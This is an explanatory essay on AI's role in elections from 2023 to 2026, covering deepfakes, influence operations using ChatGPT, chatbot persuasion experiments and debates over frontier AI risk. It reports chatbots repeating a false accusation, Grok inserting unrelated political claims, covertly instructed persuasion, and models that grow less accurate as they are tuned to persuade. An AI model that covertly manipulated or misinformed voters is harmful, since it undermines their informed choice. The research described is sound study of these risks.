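Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. It came out during the legally required media silence before the vote, when news outlets could not easily report on it. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, Robert Fico's party, by about five points. Commentators abroad soon called the election the first that a deepfake had swung.

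The recording was a deceptive fake that voters heard, but nobody measured its effect. Smer's win looked like a late swing because exit polls had wrongly put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead. People answer exit polls after they have voted, and by then the recording had been out for two days, so any votes it changed should have shown up in those polls. Smer had also led most surveys for months.

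In 2024 the researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that attention to the deepfake had obscured more important causes, including Slovaks' low trust in institutions and politicians who spread falsehoods themselves. Their argument doesn't prove that the recording was harmless. Yet the claim that it decided the election still appears in articles about AI, often without any mention of the polls.

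### The wave of 2024

More people were due to vote in 2024 than in any earlier year, and many experts predicted a flood of deepfakes. Straight Arrow's *OpenAI*, a news report on the dangers to the American vote, cited a government warning that Russia, Iran and China would try to use AI to influence it. The report also cited a 900% rise in deepfakes and similar content within a year, a figure from Clarity, a machine learning firm that sells deepfake detection software. That is a tenfold increase, but without the starting number it doesn't show how common deepfakes were. A rise from 50 to 500 would also be 900%.

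In January 2024, a case in New Hampshire seemed to confirm the fears. Between 5,000 and 25,000 people received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won easily. The political consultant behind the calls said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. Within weeks, American regulators declared AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls illegal, and they later fined him $6 million.

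Later counts found far fewer such cases than the forecasts had implied:

- A centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections.
- Meta put AI content at less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around the major elections.
- The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine Wired had collected. Half of them had no deceptive purpose, and some were candidates' own translations or openly labelled jokes. Most of the rest would have been cheap to make without AI.

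These counts miss private messages and any fake good enough to go undetected, and Meta was reporting on itself. They also give a clumsy meme the same weight as a recording released two days before a vote. Still, the forecasts were about quantity, and they were wrong by a wide margin. The survey results on AI and elections show that public worry outlasted the forecasts.

### Romania annuls a vote

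Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign for him on the video app TikTok. According to them, some 25,000 accounts had become very active two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid influencers $381,000. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

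The documents compared the campaign with Russian methods but gave little proof that Russia had run it. That month the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party said it had paid for something else. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot check it.

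Something unusual had clearly happened on TikTok, and a candidate can't rise from single figures to 23% without reaching people somehow. The open question is whether fake accounts and undeclared payments did it or whether voters simply liked the videos. One clue comes from the repeat election in May 2025, which the authorities did not let Georgescu enter. George Simion, another nationalist, took 41% in the first round, and lost the second to Nicușor Dan. In November, Georgescu and Simion together had won about 37%. The nationalist vote was therefore of similar size without the disputed campaign, which suggests that TikTok may have decided which nationalist people chose more than whether they chose one. (Anger at the annulment may also have added to Simion's total.)

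Romania is the most serious exception to the pattern. Nobody has measured how many votes the TikTok campaign changed, but more than nine million people had their votes cancelled because of the belief that it had changed enough to affect the result.

### The Talarico video

Two deepfakes depicted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas in 2026. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee openly released one as an advertisement, in which a fake Talarico spoke to the camera for more than a minute. CNN's Daniel Dale reported that it was the party's first AI creation to show a lifelike candidate talking for so long.

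The other appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began. In it, a man claiming to be a former student accused Talarico of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, former intelligence official Jessica Brandt reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers at the network analysis company Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024. Lead Stories found the real Zyon Lewis, the former student whose identity the video used, and he said he was not the man in it (*Fact Check*, 2026).

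The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims, asked chatbots about the accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it. The AI summary at the top of Google's search results also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the accusation. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards in September for the midterms.

Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, which occurs when people start asking about something before reliable sources have written about it. For a few hours, most of what has been written about a new false claim repeats the claim. Other tests fit this explanation. In August, for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled in June. All of the chatbots rejected the premise, by which time fact-checks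 had been available for weeks.

Results from such tests depend heavily on the questions. In June 2024 NewsGuard put 57 prompts to ten chatbots and reported that they repeated Russian falsehoods 32% of the time, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). The prompts were about stories that NewsGuard already knew to be Russian inventions, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users receive propaganda. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to technology companies.

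The chatbots did repeat the accusation against Talarico, so his case is better evidence of a fault in AI than anything from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The effect on voters is still unclear. Brandt argues that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but she gives no figure for how many people asked them about it. The 850,000 viewers could have been anywhere in the world, and many may already have opposed Talarico. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to get its video into chatbots.

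### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

Since 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published reports on covert campaigns whose accounts it has banned. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. A level 2 campaign stays on social media and finds little outside audience. At level 4 the mainstream press picks it up, and at level 5 prominent people repeat it.

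| OpenAI's report | Campaign | Level |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations: two from Russia, one each from China, Iran and Israel | 2 at most |
| August 2026 | Russian accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" in Israel | Low end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian comments on social media | 2 |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles under invented journalists' names | 4 |
| October 2026 | A Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 |

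The 2024 ratings come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), and the August one from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The campaigns rated highest relied least on automation, so the rise in ratings over two years is weak evidence that AI propaganda became far more powerful. The campaign closest to the popular idea of a bot army appears in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Accounts linked to China asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage fake profiles on several platforms, but OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread in any meaningful way.

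The Russian campaign that reached level 5 ran a fake research institute called the Social Research Center. People hired in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, wrote much of what it published. In May 2026, the operators said they had used a fake email address to pose as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as a war criminal, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also had ChatGPT produce fake leaked documents and scripts for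 audio recordings, and that some of the false claims spread far enough to need official denials.

However, they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, in which they claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned readers not to believe these claims. Much like Alexander Nix, the operators had to impress whoever was paying them and had no control group to show whether their work had any effect.

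The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The same operators' AI-written comments on social media drew few likes or replies.

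OpenAI found it striking that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it makes ChatGPT, and it sees only what people do with its own models. But its account of planted articles and unwitting employees is specific, and the fact-checks and official denials are public.

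A wire report on the same findings, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), carried a caption about "sophisticated propaganda against adversaries on a mass scale", although only about seven of the Iranian articles had appeared each month.

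## 2024 to 2026: what AI systems can now do to political opinions

Cambridge Analytica's software could help choose which voters saw an advertisement, but people had to write the advertisement, and the software couldn't answer a voter who disagreed. A chatbot can write a new argument for each person and reply to their objections. In most studies since 2024, chatbots have changed political opinions more than campaign advertising did in earlier experiments. Much of the effect comes from the amount of information a chatbot gives. Personal data about the user, which Alexander Nix presented as Cambridge Analytica's great advantage, adds very little.

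Most of these experiments measure persuasion in points. People rate their agreement with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100, before and after a message or conversation, and the researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group.

### Tailored messages

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute used GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available model, to write messages of about 200 words on four policy issues. Some messages used up to nine demographic and political details that the reader had just supplied, some used incorrect details, and some used none.

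On average, messages without personal details moved opinion by 6.2 points, those with correct details by 4.8 and those with incorrect details by 3.1. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. Adding more details made little difference, about 0.1 points each. On sanctions against China, the general message moved opinion clearly more than the tailored one, by 11.9 points compared with 7.3.

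Messages based on incorrect details did clearly worse than general ones. This is a problem for a method like Cambridge Analytica's, because its scores would have put about 40% of people in the wrong half of the population on a given trait.

Even this sceptical paper repeats a part of the Cambridge Analytica story that investigators never confirmed. Its introduction states that the firm "used Facebook data from 50 million voters" to target advertisements in the 2016 election.

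The result may not hold for every model. GPT-4 may have stereotyped the beliefs of, say, religious Democrats, and so written messages that put them off. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that they had not ruled out AI improving personalised persuasion, and that they expected other researchers to find gains.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about nine points. The researchers varied one factor at a time.

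| What the researchers changed | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Training for persuasion, in freely downloadable models | 2.3 points |
| Training for persuasion, in commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 points |
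| Personal data about the user | 0.4 points |

To make a chatbot more persuasive, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model many times larger. So a group that cannot afford the biggest models can still build a persuasive one that lacks a developer's safeguards.

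The personal data included the user's starting opinion and their own explanation for it. Some versions added nine more details, such as age, gender and party. This information was better than anything Cambridge Analytica had, because users supplied it themselves, while Cambridge Analytica relied on guesses from Kogan's algorithm. Yet no method of using it added more than one point. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, so using personal data had about the same effect as adding one or two more claims.

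Even the chatbots without personal data tailored their arguments, because a chatbot learns about people as it talks to them. Someone who opposes new housing because of traffic will get an answer about traffic. Tailoring may therefore still be useful, but the study shows that a database, which is what Nix was selling, adds little to what people reveal in a few minutes of conversation.

The benefit of conversation is also less settled than the benefit of information. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and Tappin's sample was far larger, and their gain from conversation is convincing, but their 200-word messages alone moved people by about seven points, roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

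### Candidates in three elections

Policy opinions are easier to change than votes, because many people have never thought much about a particular policy. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and their colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates during their campaigns. The figures here come from a Cornell University account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).

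Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The pro-Harris effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate by about ten points. Chatbots that were prevented from using facts were far less persuasive.

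Nature Asia, part of the journal's publisher, pointed out that participants in the experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not carry over to real politics. Knowing this could have put people on their guard, but the chatbot also had their full attention, which it might not get in a real campaign.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot conversations with a three-minute video and with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. In their two experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos.

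The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to build rapport, listen and show compassion, following training materials for doorstep canvassers. In the 19-model study, instructions based on this style of canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The Nature chatbots mostly relied on politeness and evidence. The two teams also used different comparisons. Chen and colleagues showed videos to people in the same experiment, while the Nature team's figure depends on tests from earlier elections.

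### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage was 5.6 points over the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary online workers.

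The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did as well as the debaters, who had by then received eight hours of coaching on how the AI had beaten them.

In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence.

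This is better evidence than an opinion rating because people gave up money. But the sum was small and they had only just received it, and the canvassers had to type, which probably suits them less than talking. When the same people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

Effects on opinions also fade. In the 19-model study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that support for one policy was about 13 points higher right after persuasion and 5 points higher five weeks later. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to hold its conversations shortly before polling day or repeat them.

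### How accurate the claims were

The "factual claims" in these studies are statements that somebody could check, and many were wrong. In the 19-model study, 81% of claims counted as accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100 in an automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

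The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would make about 22 claims in a conversation, 30% of them (six or seven) inaccurate. An average chatbot in the study made about six claims, 16% of them (about one) inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Waldron suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

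In the 2026 contest, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). In the Nature study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries. If both sides in an election used such chatbots, voters could get more misinformation from one side than the other, even if the chatbots were equally persuasive.

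The danger is therefore different from the one people feared in 2018, that Cambridge Analytica could find a voter's hidden weakness and exploit it without the voter noticing. A chatbot makes its arguments openly, and a voter could check each claim, but few people can check 22 claims in nine minutes.

### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade, but in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to change their views once you have it. In the experiments, the researchers paid people for their attention.

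Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a campaign advertisement. For the advertisement, they started with the five-point effect that lasted a month in their experiment. They kept only 1% of it because real viewers pay less attention, and 1% was the lowest figure that any of 12 experts had suggested. At that rate, the advertisement persuades one person for every 2,000 showings, which cost $100 at five cents each.

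The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. If the five-point effect carried over in full, as they assumed, every 20 conversations would persuade one person, for $74. Recruiting from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, lowered that to $48.

The comparison favors the chatbot, because it cuts the advertisement's effect by 99% and leaves the chatbot's unchanged. The experts' median estimate was that a real advertisement would keep 14% of its effect. With that figure, persuading someone with an advertisement would cost about $7, much less than with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues chose the lower figure because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, and they acknowledged that they might be overstating the chatbot's effect. They also doubted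 that campaigns could persuade people this way on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

The best answer to Simon is that voters already go to chatbots on their own. About a quarter of eligible American voters have asked one about a candidate while deciding how to vote, according to a civic organisation quoted in *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post. Whoever controls a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy these voters' attention. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A company could make its chatbot promote a political claim in ways that users would be less likely to notice.

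For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters to have at least ten conversations a week with it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

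Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The secret arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had added features to steer people towards economics, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. The arguments were also weak, usually a few dozen words in a conversation about something else. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received at least one such argument at 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

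The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the secret arguments were weeks old. But even people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to make a secret argument in the last 24 hours moved by only 0.099.

The users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

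These results support Simon, and so do data from a real chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for one week in September 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A quarter of voters could still have asked about a candidate, since someone who has 200 conversations in a year and asks once has spent 0.5% of them on the subject, but a single question is very little exposure.

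The experiment does not show what a determined company could do, because the researchers gave the model only a mild instruction and, unlike Hackenburg and Tappin, did not train it to persuade. Even a one-point change could matter in a close election if a chatbot with millions of users produced it. Velez and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller on a divisive issue or in a prominent race, where people's views are more fixed.

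### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI heavily in 2026, but they spent a great deal on ordinary one-way advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 election cycle. That implies campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024, so the ratio mainly reflects how little they spent then. About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Many used AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

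Republicans lost heavily. In Texas, James Talarico won his Senate race although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

Experiments on political advertising have found small effects, and nothing in the chatbot studies suggests that generating the pictures with AI would make those effects much larger. This is a better reason to doubt the advertisements' power than the defeat, which does not show that they failed, just as Trump's victory did not show that Cambridge Analytica had succeeded.

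Some campaigns used chatbots to text voters, a method closer to the experiments. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used them even though he described himself as "pretty against AI." Campaigns give a chatbot approved material, and it can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some campaigns use chatbots only to ask voters what they care about, while others use them to try to change voters' minds.

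These chatbots also need people to reply. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business expected AI to be revolutionary, while others thought texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve. The data the chatbots collect may be more useful than their arguments. A voter who tells a chatbot they are worried about property taxes gives the campaign more reliable information than a personality score guessed from Facebook likes.

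Other campaigns tried to influence what ordinary chatbots said about their candidates. An official at Run for Something, a liberal group that recruits candidates, claimed in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates had "an immense amount of control" over these answers. Reuters saw a presentation that Visigent, a Texas firm, had written for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paying for articles on websites that chatbots often cite, and revising the material until the chatbots' answers matched the campaign's platform.

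This approach deals with Simon's objection, because the voter starts the conversation. But Visigent's presentation was a sales pitch, as Nix's talk had been, and Reuters reported no evidence that such work had changed any votes. The chatbots' mistakes are better documented. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. A wrong answer about how to vote can keep someone from casting a valid vote without changing their political opinions.

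Consultants have meanwhile returned to the 2016 promise of campaigns tailored to individual voters. Sara Fagen, political director in George W. Bush's White House, told an audience at Harvard in September that AI would eventually let a campaign press a button and give 20 million people "20 million different campaigns", though she did not expect this by 2028 (Pazzanese (2026), in *You like Ike*). In a sense it was already possible in 2024, when GPT-4 wrote a separate message for each reader in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, but those messages were no more persuasive than a good general one.

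## 2018 to 2026: did the scandals help or distort attention to more capable AI?

Cambridge Analytica's voter scores had no effect until someone used them to buy advertising. AI safety researchers today worry about **frontier AI**, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can now carry out long tasks by themselves. One risk is **loss of control**, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The scandals might have prepared governments and the public for such risks, or they might have taught people to look for the wrong danger.

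The scandals may have helped by giving people a concrete example of misuse, leading to stronger regulators, and giving AI developers a reason to be careful early on. The claim about developers is the easiest to check because some of them wrote down their reasons.

### Caution that began before the scandal

In February 2018, a month before the scandal broke, 26 authors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which described attacks that AI could make possible within about five years. One was a campaign of personalised messages to affect how people in swing districts vote. They cited Kosinski's 2013 paper on Facebook likes as evidence that software could already predict personality from profiles, and thought that more sophisticated AI might let groups send "precisely the right message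 at precisely the right time".

This is close to what Alexander Nix was selling, but the report does not mention his firm in its chapter on political risks or cite any article about it. The firm may still have influenced the report, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Motherboard had published its article on Cambridge Analytica in English the month before, and some of those present had probably read it.

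The authors were not always careful about what the technology could do. They wrote that bots had "demonstrated the ability" to influence political beliefs, but said on the next page that it was unclear how far political bots succeeded in shaping public opinion. The second statement fits the later evidence better.

Brundage and colleagues made two proposals that AI companies later adopted in some form. The first was that researchers should assess a system's risks before publishing it and withhold some details if necessary, for example with software that imitates a particular person's voice. The second was to let people use a system remotely, on its owner's computers and conditions, without giving them the code.

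In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, about twelve times the size of the first version, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

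Although OpenAI's caution came after the scandal, the simplest explanation is that Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Miles Brundage acted on ideas they had published before most people had heard of Cambridge Analytica. Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when they co-wrote the 2018 report, and Brundage, its lead author, joined later that year. OpenAI was also worried about mass-produced text, which has more in common with Russian fake accounts than with a consultancy that scored voters.

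GPT-2 is also an awkward example for people who think early caution was a success. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and the flood of fake news from GPT-2 never came. The delay made other researchers wait about nine months, but it gave OpenAI practice in holding a model back. The company provided its next model, GPT-3, through remote access. That arrangement later let it see and ban the accounts behind the Russian and Iranian campaigns, which would have been impossible if the operators had run the model on their own computers.

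### What regulators gained

The scandal gave regulators new powers, at least in Britain. In March 2018, the Information Commissioner needed a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's offices, and it took her about four days to get one. The government amended a data protection bill already before Parliament so that the regulator could demand urgent information within 24 hours, and so that destroying information the regulator had requested became a crime. Both changes addressed problems the investigation had exposed.

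Data protection powers can also be applied to frontier AI. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. But the authority used the GDPR, which predates the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so it could have done the same without the scandal.

The power to regulate data is also poorly suited to many of the risks from capable models. A model trained entirely on text its developer had the right to use could still help someone break into a hospital's computers. A data regulator can ask where the text came from, but testing what the model can do requires different expertise.

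### Social media as an example of misalignment

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, took an example from social media that is closer to loss of control. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he used the software that chooses what people see online to explain **misalignment**, in which an AI system pursues a goal that differs from what people want. Companies gave the software the goal of getting more clicks, which it can do by learning what each user likes or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell argued that the software had learned to change users, and that this pushed them towards extreme views.

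Suppose a user opens an app ten times. A moderate article has a 30% chance of getting a click on each visit. An extreme article has only a 25% chance on the first visit, but seeing it makes the user like such articles more, which raises the chance to 40% on every later visit. Software that maximizes only the next click will show moderate articles and get three clicks on average. Software that maximizes clicks over all ten visits will show extreme articles and get 0.25 + 9 × 0.40 = 3.85 on average. The user becomes more extreme even though the company doesn't want that and the software is only maximizing clicks.

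This is a better introduction to loss of control than Cambridge Analytica, because the harm would come from a system doing exactly what its owner told it to do. But the evidence that it has happened is weak. The mechanism needs software that plans ahead, and software that predicts only the next click isn't optimised to change anyone. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. After three months they found no detectable change in how polarised these users were. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, and the users' friends kept their usual feeds.

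The scandal may have made Russell's readers more willing to believe him. If so, they accepted one unproven claim about manipulation because they believed another.

### A culprit with stolen data

The first argument that the scandals distorted the picture is that people were in control. Kogan chose to collect the data, Nix chose to sell the scores, and campaign staff chose whether to use them, so stopping these people would have stopped everything. Somebody who learned about the dangers of AI from this story would look for a dishonest company and ask how it got its data.

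Loss of control could happen at an honest company that had broken no law, so it needs different remedies. Consent rules and prosecutions can deter another Kogan, but they do not help engineers find out whether a model will behave as well in use as it did in testing, or whether they can shut it down.

Deliberate misuse is also a real part of the risk from frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues wrote only about this kind of risk and left accidents to other researchers. Many of today's worst fears also involve misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon. Cambridge Analytica is a reasonable example of misuse, although a weak one, because its tool probably didn't do what the firm said it did. The scandal distorts attention to more capable AI only if people take misuse to be the whole problem.

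### The consultancy and the platform

Just after the ICO published its findings, Jennifer Cobbe, who studies technology and law at Cambridge, called the firm's product "snake oil" and said the firm had ended up "functioning as a distraction" in *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy* (Cobbe, 2020). She thought people had blamed simple technological causes for problems with complicated social and economic origins, which required "magical thinking" about what the technology could do. She thought the real problem was Facebook, which gave every campaign the tools to target voters and made its money by analysing what its users did. She wanted governments to ban advertising based on people's behaviour and to regulate recommendation algorithms heavily.

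Cobbe went too far in one respect, writing that the ICO had seemingly found no significant breaches of the law, although the ICO had prosecuted SCL Elections.

The scandal also brought Mark Zuckerberg before the Senate and led to a $5 billion fine, so it is hard to see the episode purely as a distraction from Facebook. A fairer complaint is that Facebook was punished mostly for letting outsiders take the data, while its own use of the data continued.

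Like Russell, Cobbe was worried about software that millions of people use every day and that its owners designed to hold their attention. If the scandal had led to a long public debate about how such software chooses what to show, people would have learned something useful about systems with badly chosen goals. Instead they mostly argued about who had taken the data and whether it had elected Trump.

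Cobbe also wrote that some platforms' algorithms "systematically recommend disinformation", a factual claim that needed more support than she gave it. A claim that blames the platforms needs a control group as much as one that blames the consultancy.

### Present harms against future ones

In March 2018 The Next Web told readers to worry about Cambridge Analytica instead of killer robots. Many critics made the same kind of argument after ChatGPT appeared, usually citing biased algorithms or job losses as the present harm. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates extreme risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought stories about superintelligence could distract from more pressing problems.

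The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms has several steps that each need evidence, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds most of them weak. One step is that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment, which then take attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Another step is that technology executives use distant risks to avoid rules on present ones. This is more plausible, especially when the executives ask to regulate themselves. The paper concludes that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

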